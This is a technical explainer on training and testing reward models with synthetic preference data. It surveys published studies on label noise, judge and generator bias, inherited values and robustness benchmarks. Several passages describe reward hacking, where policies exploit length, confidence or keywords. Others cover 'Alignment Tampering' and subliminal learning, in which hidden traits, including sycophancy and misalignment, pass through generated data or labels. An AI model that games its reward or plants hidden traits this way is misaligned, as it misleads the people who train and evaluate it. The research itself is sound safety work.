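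Training a reward model on synthetic data before human data can help even when preference accuracy doesn't show it. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model on synthetic data without preferences, to tell whether two answers came from the same language model, and then trained it on human rankings. Without the first stage, the reward model was still competitive at predicting preferences, but a policy trained with it averaged 60.8 across 20 benchmarks, compared with 63.2 with the first stage and 56.5 before any reinforcement learning. Unlike ordinary reward models, this one needs a good reference answer for every prompt it scores.

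These results support having a first stage, but they don't show that two stages beat one pool of the same pairs, which is the choice the team faces. With 320 pairs, the last stage would be either a few training steps or many passes over the same examples. The team chooses one pool, with 25% of the weight on human-labelled pairs.

### When to stop

Training for too long lets a reward model memorise its wrong labels. In the illustration, each synthetic label is either right or wrong under the written rule, and 10% are wrong. A model that ranked every pair correctly and gave each order a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of

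−0.9 · ln 0.9 − 0.1 · ln 0.1 = 0.33

If the loss on the synthetic training pairs falls well below 0.33, the model has learned to predict even the wrong labels. It may have memorised them, or it may be using a feature that correlates with the errors, such as length.

Stopping too early is also risky. Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Their reward model reached 82% on the first group almost at once, but it started at 57% on the second and improved only slowly. Overall accuracy would have looked respectable long before the model had learned much beyond a preference for longer answers.

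The usual rule is to keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, as Wang and colleagues did in their second stage. *Self-Taught Evaluators* held out examples from both sources, plus synthetic pairs about safety and code to catch failures outside the training subjects. Held-out synthetic pairs alone would be a poor guide because they contain the same kinds of error as the training set. The team uses its 60 calibration pairs, which were never used in training, and separately checks those in which the better answer is the shorter one.

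Banerjee and colleagues found that the share of a policy's answers that end mid-sentence is an easily measured warning sign. As Olmo 3's win rate fell, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. They recommend running a full evaluation when the share rises sharply, but a steady share doesn't prove that further training is safe.

### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

The 200 audited pairs have both a synthetic and a human label, which makes them useful for more than training. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses such pairs to correct an estimate based on many model labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of applications to AI evaluation. The estimate is

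model labels on all pairs − (model labels on checked pairs − human labels on checked pairs)

Suppose a team wants to know how often the longer answer is better in 1,800 of its pairs that came from opposite instructions, 100 of which were audited. The longer answer is labelled better in 70% of the 1,800 pairs. In the audited pairs, the synthetic labels mark it as better 72 times, but the human reader prefers it only 64 times. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

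The margin of error depends on how often the human and model labels disagree. Here they disagree on ten pairs, and the margin is 6 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of 9 points, and the team would need about 250 of them to match the corrected estimate. If the model labels were much worse, the correction could add more noise than it removed, so a later version of the method, PPI++, adjusts how much they contribute. In both versions, the checked pairs must be drawn at random from the same set as the rest, which rules out the hand-written calibration pairs.

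In nine of the ten disagreements, the synthetic label wrongly favours the longer answer. If the errors were random, only about four would, because the longer answer is better in most pairs. The team's label noise therefore depends on length, and the loss that corrects for random noise won't remove it.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the training loss. They took the DPO loss on all the model-labelled pairs and subtracted the difference that using the model's labels instead of human ones made to the loss on the human-labelled pairs. They also reweighted the human-labelled pairs, because other language models may have written the answers in them.

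The correction is zero for pairs on which the human and the language model agree. When they disagree, it equals the score gap, measured in the direction of the language model's label. Minimising it therefore pushes the scores towards the human label at a constant rate, even after the pair is in the right order. With 20 disagreements among 200 audited pairs, a large enough reward model could memorise those 20 and lower the loss without limit, so early stopping would be important.

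Xia and colleagues built a different bias into the AI labels for each of three tasks. 20% of the pairs had trusted labels. The table shows how often the trained policy's answer won.

| Task and bias in the AI labels | Plain mixture | Corrected loss | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews; first position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries; length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
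| Dialogue; the judge's own style | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The trusted labels came from other models, not people, and those same models also judged the wins. With a different judge, the gains on summaries and dialogue shrank to 2.2 and 1.6 points. When only 5% of the summary pairs (still more than 700) had trusted labels, there was almost no gain with that second judge. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar method for image generators, with the largest gains where the synthetic labels were furthest from human preferences.

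With 200 audited pairs, the team is better off using the correction to find the bias than putting it into the loss. The team adds 400 tie pairs with answers of very different lengths, so that the tie loss works against the length bias. In 100 of these pairs, the longer answer is a padded copy of the shorter one, and a person has checked that nothing else changed.

### Repeated rounds

A reward model can label new pairs to train its successor. The best-known example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which Yuan and colleagues used one model as both policy and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging answers, then ran two rounds of DPO on pairs the model had labelled itself. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second, and it also became better at judging answers. It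 did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggests that the DPO rounds mainly helped it use knowledge it already had.

Despite its name, the self-rewarding loop relied on other models. A separate model wrote the prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive versions of the model being trained to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off in practice.

The noise formula explains how a model can improve on its own labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a reward model with enough data still learns the right order, and the labels it produces are more accurate than the ones it learned from. Errors that depend on length can grow instead. In the earlier example, people preferred the shorter answer 60% of the time, but the labels favoured the longer one 52% of the time. The trained reward model ranks the longer answer first, so if it gives hard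 labels, the next round's labels favour the longer answer every time. Soft labels would keep the figure near 52%, which is still wrong but no worse than before.

Variety can also disappear over several rounds, even if nobody selects against it. Suppose the team generated 20 prompts from each of its 120 seeds, drew 120 of the results at random, and used only those as the next seeds. Some of the original seeds would have several descendants in the draw and others none. On average, about 77 of the original 120 would still have descendants after one round, 57 after two and 46 after three. Selecting prompts or answers by score would probably speed up the loss, because the survivors would also share whatever features the reward model scores highly.

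Putting all 120 original seeds back into every round stops families from dying out, though the prompts within each family may still grow more alike. It does not correct biased labels, which need a check from outside the loop, such as a person who looks up the facts, because a judge trained on the reward model's labels is likely to repeat the reward model's mistakes. If the team runs a second round, it will audit another 200 pairs and compare the share of errors that favour the longer answer with the nine in ten it found this time.

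## What a reward model picks up from the model that wrote its data

In the illustration, one language model wrote most of the answers and another developer's model checked the labels. The reward model is itself trained from a third language model. All three can affect its scores. The reward model can learn to reward the first model's style instead of the quality of the answer, the checking model's biases can skew the labels, and values from the base model can persist through training. Generated text may also carry a model's traits in patterns that no reader would notice.

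### The generator's style

A habit that appears equally in both of the generator's answers to a prompt should do little harm, because it cancels out of the difference between their scores. The reward model learns to reward or penalize style when the two answers come from different writers, as in *CHIMED-GPT*. This may also happen when one model writes both, because a generator told to write a bad answer departs from its usual style.

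If a reward model has only seen good corrections in the phrasing of the language model that wrote its data, it may not recognise a good correction that is worded differently.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how closely rewards follow the style of particular language models. For a language model m, an answer y and a prompt x, they computed

typicality = ln P_m(y|x) / bytes(y) − the median of the same quantity for the other language models

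A positive value means that the answer is more predictable under m than under the other models. Dividing by the length in bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens. The researchers computed this value for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 answers by 24 language models, and correlated it with the scores of five reward models.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Squaring these suggests that typicality accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4–16% for those language models. The correlations don't prove that the reward models respond to style itself, because answers typical of a language model may also be better or worse than others.

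Fein and colleagues could reduce simpler biases, such as length bias, after training. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, then removed it. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. They consider some biases, including sensitivity to model style, too entangled with useful signals to remove this way.

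Some of the sensitivity probably comes from the preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares how reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models trained on the Tülu project's preference data favoured Tülu's answers more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

Search models offer a more controlled comparison. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), the search model Contriever strongly favored human-written passages after training on a human-written collection (+96 on a relative scale). It favored model-written passages after training on a model-written version of the same collection (−50). The shift could be much smaller in a reward model, which learns to rank better and worse answers rather than match passages to questions.

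### The judge's taste

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that learned from a related generator. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and each smaller "student" model learned to imitate one set of answers. Two students then answered the same questions, and the two models they had learned from judged the answers.

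The leakage score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score would be 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than the average of 50%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a second student model, so much of the effect may be specific to Gemini.

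The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. But a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers' habits were detectable in the answers.

These students learned from whole answers. In a version closer to how preference data is made, GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of answers, and the students learned from the labels through DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%. A judge's preferences can apparently pass through labels alone, though much more weakly than through text. Both experiments measured policies, so a separate reward model might absorb more or less.

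Other evidence suggests that language models largely share the same taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between human-written descriptions of products, papers and films and descriptions written by the same five models. The analysis adjusted for how attractive each writer's text was to all the models, and for how much each model favoured model-written text in general. It found that models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

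The shared preference was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point own-model premium, but could easily have missed a two-point one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin declares a business interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

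The two studies may both be right. When the alternative is human-written, a strong shared preference for model-written text could hide smaller differences between models. Those differences matter more when two models' students are compared directly. The later studies that Żatuchin reviews also have mixed results. In one, with 20 judges and answers of equal quality, eight judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers. Another found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

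Models may share a preference for surface features such as length, structure and jargon. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), such features had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. If most judges favor these features, the team can't avoid the problem by choosing a judge from another developer.

### The base model's values

A reward model starts with everything its base model learned from ordinary text, and preference training may leave much of it in place. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

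The reward models built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40–0.43 standard deviations. Christian and colleagues had earlier compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma to variants of "Love".

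The same difference appears in the base models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues scored each word by the log of the ratio of its probability under Llama to its probability under Gemma, much like the implicit reward in DPO. They weighted this score by the word's average probability so that words that were improbable under both models didn't dominate. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

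To see whether preference data could remove the difference, they trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. Qwen still differed from both Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. Public reward models from another group had a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its values too.

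The 3,720 pairs in the illustration are less than 4% of 100,000, and all of them concern premises. On other questions, such as whether to encourage a user's ambition or remind them of their family, the reward model will probably stay close to its base model. But one-word answers are an unusual test, and they don't show how much these values affect the scores of full-length answers.

### Hidden signals in generated text

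Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that language models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes everything except the numbers. A student model trained on these sequences sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal, although it has never seen the instruction. One explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher picks, and that the weight changes that help the student match those digits also make "cat" more likely.

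Preference labels alone can also pass on a judge's preferences. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write five number sequences for each prompt. They used a second copy of the model as the judge and measured how much its probability for each sequence rose when it was told to love a certain animal. They labeled the sequence with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. DPO on these pairs raised the student model's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9. The effect was weakest for pandas.

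Magistrali and colleagues isolated the trait by subtracting the score of a neutral judge, which an ordinary labelling process would not do. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's whole score as the reward. They compared students whose judges preferred different animals, in 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals. In 17 of these, the student moved measurably towards its judge's animal. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the animal the student actually named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

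Real preference data can also carry hidden traits between unrelated models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took an existing preference dataset and selected the pairs whose labels agreed best with a prompt describing a trait. Training on these pairs made models sycophantic or misaligned, including models other than the one used to select the pairs. They deliberately selected for one trait, but a judge that filters pairs also selects those that agree with its preferences.

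Hu and colleagues also developed a way to detect such traits. They keep the model's weights fixed and train a list of vectors, used as a system prompt, to fit the dataset. They then ask the model to put that prompt into words and keep the wording that fits the data best. In the number experiments, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The method also recovered descriptions of the traits in the selected preference data.

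Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable way for traits to spread. They found it only with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect grew and then shrank as the matrices got larger, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training.

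LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues strengthened the effect by training only the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors. Teams also use LoRA for reward models, as Christian and colleagues did. But none of these experiments involved training a separate reward model on generated pairs, so we don't know how large any effect would be there. For the team in the illustration, visible differences in style are a more pressing concern.

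### When the policy writes the answers being compared

A reward model can learn a bias even if every label is right. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy whose better answers tended to mention AI, relevant or not, while its worse answers did not. They then built preference pairs from its answers. The judge rated only helpfulness and harmlessness, but it preferred the answers that mentioned AI because they tended to be better. In 41% of the pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

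A reward model trained on the judge's pairs could not separate the keyword from quality. In new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer mentioning AI higher 77% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 20% to 60%. Brand promotion and political messages showed the same kind of increase.

More impartial scoring did not solve the problem. Four public reward models preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. But best-of-N with these models still selected more answers that mentioned AI, because those answers were better. RRM, which re-pairs answers with other prompts, slowed the growth of the bias during reinforcement learning but also limited the improvement in quality. Selection stopped amplifying the bias only when the answers with and without it were about equally good.

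Hahm and colleagues built this policy on purpose and leave open whether the pattern arises in ordinary training. A milder version could easily arise by accident. For example, the generator's accurate answers about cold sores might usually name one brand of antiviral cream, while its inaccurate answers name none. A careful reader would label every pair correctly, but the reward model could still learn to favour the brand. It might not take many such pairs. When only 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset tied the keyword to quality, the bias grew about as much as it did with the original data. In the illustration, 5% of the synthetic pairs would be about 170.

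### What each remedy reaches

Using several generators makes the data less dependent on one model's style. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained Llama models to imitate answers written by one language model, four language models or people, then had them judge news summaries. The table shows how much the trained models favoured their own summaries over others, and model-written summaries over human ones, with zero meaning no preference. The generators were all small models.

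| Training data | 8B judge: own summaries | 8B judge: model-written | 70B judge: own summaries | 70B judge: model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.258 | 0.558 | 0.238 | 0.620 |
| One generator | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.122 | 0.598 |
| Four generators | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.115 | 0.488 |
| People | −0.013 | −0.013 | 0.060 | 0.498 |

Four generators were only slightly better than one at reducing self-preference. They also left most of the larger judge's preference for model-written text in place, and when the generators were larger, it hardly changed. Some of that preference may be justified, if the model-written summaries were better. These judges learned by imitation, so the figures may not apply to reward models. A team that uses several generators for preference pairs should have the same one write both answers to a prompt. Otherwise, the reward model can learn which generator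 usually wins.

Using a judge unrelated to the generator reduces the bias that comes from the two models being related. When Li and colleagues replaced the teachers as judges with other models from the same series, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With older series from the same developers, it fell to 2.8%. The team in the illustration already has a judge from another developer. An unrelated judge doesn't reduce preferences that most language models share, or a bias tied to quality, which an impartial judge will also reward.

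When people write both answers in a pair, the text is free of the generator's style and any hidden signals. If people write only the chosen answers, the reward model can predict the label from who wrote each answer. A language model that labels or selects the pairs can still bias the data toward its own preferences, so people need to do the labeling and selection too. In the illustration, only the 120 seeds meet this standard, and they carry about 9% of the weight given to preference pairs in training.

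Matching style within pairs takes fewer resources. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers before judging, keeping the content the same. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, removing stylistic habits cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Counterfactual pairs match style more closely because most of the text is identical. If both versions of a cold sore answer name the same brand of cream, the reward model can't learn to favour that brand from the pair. But an edit could still contain hidden patterns even if it doesn't change the visible style.

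None of these remedies removes the base model's values, which are in the reward model before training on any pairs. More preference data can weaken them, but Christian and colleagues needed far more than a few thousand pairs. A team with only that many has more influence over these values through its choice of base model.

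## Testing whether the reward model became more robust

The team in the illustration has trained its augmented reward model on 3,720 preference pairs and 400 tie pairs. For comparison, it trains a baseline from the same base model on the 120 seeds alone. The augmented model could be better in accuracy, robustness or generalisation. Accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly among the kind it was built for. A robust model keeps the right ranking when something irrelevant changes, such as an answer's length, and when a policy is trained to maximise its scores. A model that generalises also correctly ranks pairs on subjects and from writers not in its training data. A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others, so the team runs six tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

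| Test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Sealed test set | Accuracy on the team's own kind of pair |
| New topics and new writers | Generalisation to other subjects and other people's examples |
| Edits that keep the meaning | Robustness to wording, length and format |
| Answers from unfamiliar models | Generalisation to other styles of answer |
| Best-of-N at growing N | Robustness to selection |
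| A short policy run | Robustness to training |

### The sealed test set

The baseline ranks 96 of the 120 sealed pairs correctly, or 80%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.8 · 0.2 / 120), or about 7 points. The augmented model ranks 108 correctly, or 90%, with a margin of about 5 points. Both models ranked the same pairs, so the overlap between these two ranges is a poor basis for comparing them.

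The augmented model fixes 18 of the baseline's 24 errors and makes 6 new ones. The other 96 pairs don't help decide which model is better, since both models got them right or both got them wrong. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 changes would be as likely to be a new error as a fix, and the chance of 18 or more fixes would be 0.011. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.02 (exact McNemar test). Accuracy is 10 points higher with the augmented model, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18.

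The same gain would be weaker evidence if the models disagreed more often. With 22 fixes and 10 new errors, accuracy would still rise to 90%, but p would be 0.05. The calculation also assumes that the team uses the sealed set only once. If the team tested five versions on it that were no better than the baseline, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 could be more than one in five.

A clear overall gain can hide a loss on one kind of question. Only 24 of the sealed pairs have borderline premises. If one of the fixes and four of the new errors fell among them, the augmented model would have got worse on the hardest cases. But a split this uneven is common by chance (p = 0.38), so the team would need more borderline pairs to tell whether the loss was real. The team also can't tell from the sealed set which part of the new data helped. To find out, they would have to train another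 model on the same number of pairs, leaving out the edited pairs and ties.

### New topics and new writers

Because the same people wrote the seeds and the sealed pairs, the team asks five outsiders to write 20 pairs each from the written rule alone. Half of these pairs cover subjects absent from the training prompts, such as beekeeping. If the augmented model beats the baseline on the sealed pairs but not on the outsiders' pairs, it has probably learned the team's habits instead of the rule. With 50 pairs on new subjects, the margin of error is about 11 points at 80% accuracy, so this test can detect only a large failure.

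Public benchmarks can show whether the new training has damaged the reward model's general ability. The most widely used has been *RewardBench* (2024). Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. It covers factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. In most of these domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

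The ties domain is useful for a team that has trained on tie pairs. Its questions have several right answers, as when the model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Part of the drop comes from having to beat three wrong answers instead of one. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would win all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. In the paper's table, Skywork-Reward-V2 leads with 84.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scores 79.5%. The best score for following exact instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", is 66.3%. The general-purpose judges in the table date from mid-2025 or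 earlier, so the strongest models of 2026 would probably do better.

### Edits that keep the meaning

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some edits follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, paraphrases and speech recognition mistakes. A third group applies only to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program.

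All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy when the test pairs were edited, and some fell below chance. In the original mathematics pairs, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one follows a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The scalar model that ranked first on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models on paraphrased answers in two ways. One treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the same human rating as the original. The other tied the two scores together with

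loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the human rating, y′ is the paraphrase and α sets the strength of the tie. The table shows accuracy before and after the edits.

| Pairs | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrases tied to originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
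| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Tying the scores worked better than simply adding data, and it helped with edits that were nothing like paraphrases. But Wu and colleagues measure robustness by the size of the drop, which can be misleading. On safety, tying the scores shrank the drop from about 9 points to 6, although accuracy on the edited pairs fell as well. On harder chat it roughly halved the drop, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. A team should report both accuracies and not only the difference. (Crome's gain on this benchmark, which Srivastava and colleagues measured with three base models, was a gain in accuracy on the edited pairs.)

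Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tested whether style can outweigh a small factual error. They wrote each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. They compared every right answer with every wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Hard accuracy is the reward model's accuracy on the three comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

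In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but the score only fell to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. The best model of October 2024 averaged 70.1% overall, but its hard accuracy was 46.6%, below chance. The best reward models very probably score well above those figures now, but small models with ordinary training can still fall below chance on the hard pairs, as the plain 4-billion-parameter model in *DynaCF* did in 2026.

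In the illustration, the team edits copies of the sealed pairs after training is over. A script adds typing errors, and a person paraphrases the answers and pads the worse ones until they are longer than the better ones. If the augmented model still beats the baseline on the padded pairs, a preference for longer answers can't explain its advantage.

### Answers from unfamiliar models

Hand-written answers show little about how a reward model handles the style of other language models. The team therefore collects several answers to each sealed prompt from each of three models unrelated to the generator, the judge or the base model. A person then labels pairs of answers from the same model and pairs from different models. If the reward model does well on same-model pairs but badly on different-model pairs, it is probably rewarding some models' styles. The policy the team plans to improve should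 also supply answers.

Benchmarks can have the same flaw as training data. In *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote both answers to most prompts, but for harmful requests it wrote only the refusals, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers. A reward model could get those pairs right by recognising which model wrote each answer. The top model scored 95.7% on safety and only 54.5% on code. This shortcut may explain part of the gap, but harmful content is also easier to spot than a bug.

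### How well benchmark scores predict policy results

The first four tests use fixed answers. Several groups have checked how well accuracy on fixed answers predicts the quality of a policy that uses the reward model. *RewardBench 2* has the largest comparison, which used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. *R-Align* (2026) covers generative reward models. Lamparth and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels.

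| Source of the accuracy score | How the policy used the reward model | Correlation with policy results |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench, in Wen and colleagues' experiment | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| RewardBench, in Wen and colleagues' experiment | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| *RM-Bench* | Reinforcement learning | 0.55 |
| Three benchmarks in *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
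| Pairs on the training prompts, in Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Accuracy predicts best-of-N better than it predicts reinforcement learning. The exact figures are less reliable, because they depend on which reward models each group compared. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The models in *R-Align* all had label accuracies of 73–76% on one benchmark, which left little variation to correlate. On that benchmark, a score that also checked the models' written reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The *RM-Bench* figure comes from only four reward models and could be chance (p = 0.07).

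*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies the models produced. In reinforcement learning experiments with 17 reward models, *RewardBench 2* found that any model scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, provided the reward model suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score.

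Shang and colleagues explain why the same error can matter for one policy and not for another. In their simplified model of training, the push on an answer is

push = π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect. Nor does an error matter much if the bad answer still scores below average.

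Suppose a policy answers the flu question with the full correction 1% of the time, and 30% of the time it just recommends rest without mentioning the false premise. If the correction scores 1, the mediocre answer scores 0.8, and everything else scores −1, the average score is −0.44. The push toward each answer is its probability times the amount its score exceeds that average, which is 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.014 for the correction. Training therefore mostly teaches the policy to recommend rest. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would lead the policy to the correction sooner.

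Shang and colleagues therefore propose ignoring a ranking error when the worse answer scores below the average of the policy's own answers. This measure usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own test, which covers individual users' preferences, correlates with policy results much more strongly than other benchmarks do. For a new preference, the team has to measure the policy directly.

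### Best-of-N at growing N

The team samples 64 answers to each sealed prompt from its policy, then takes each reward model's highest-scoring answer among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. A person who doesn't know which model chose which answer compares the choices. At two minutes each, 360 comparisons take 12 hours, or less if the models often choose the same answer. As the number of answers to choose from (N) grows, a robust reward model's choices should improve, or at least not get worse. If the scores rise while the chosen answers get worse, the selected answers are increasingly ones that the model overrates. A test at a single N can miss this. Wu and colleagues, for instance, tested their reward models only at N = 64, where the choices of the model with tied paraphrases won up to 59% of comparisons with those of the standard model.

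The team also has to measure shortcuts among answers to the same prompt, because best-of-N only compares those. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that subtracts the part of the score that length predicts. Across all answers to all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12 in absolute value, and three of the five reward models switched to preferring shorter answers. For two of the five, best-of-N picked worse answers than before the correction.

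### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction removes one shortcut and the policy exploits another. In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran the training four times at each of three values of λ.

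| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended facts) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident while getting more facts wrong, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Measuring only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy close to where they started, so the penalty caused the change.

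The explanation is less certain than the result. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a policy under pressure to be brief drops hedging because it takes words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher in any case. They didn't measure whether this reward model's scores depended more on confidence as training went on. The rise in confidence is small next to the fall in accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that one led to the other. It used a single policy, reward model and set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for the final TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

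Their proof explains why a fixed test set can miss this kind of failure. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features of the policy's answers follow a normal distribution. Removing the reward's weight on length then changes the trained policy's average for any other feature j by

change in j = −(1/β) · cov(j, length) · w

where w is the weight that was removed, β is the price of drifting from the starting policy, and cov(j, length) measures how feature j varies with length in the starting policy's answers. If that policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance is negative and confidence rises. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence stays the same. A test set of fixed answers can reveal w, but not how the features go together in another policy's answers.

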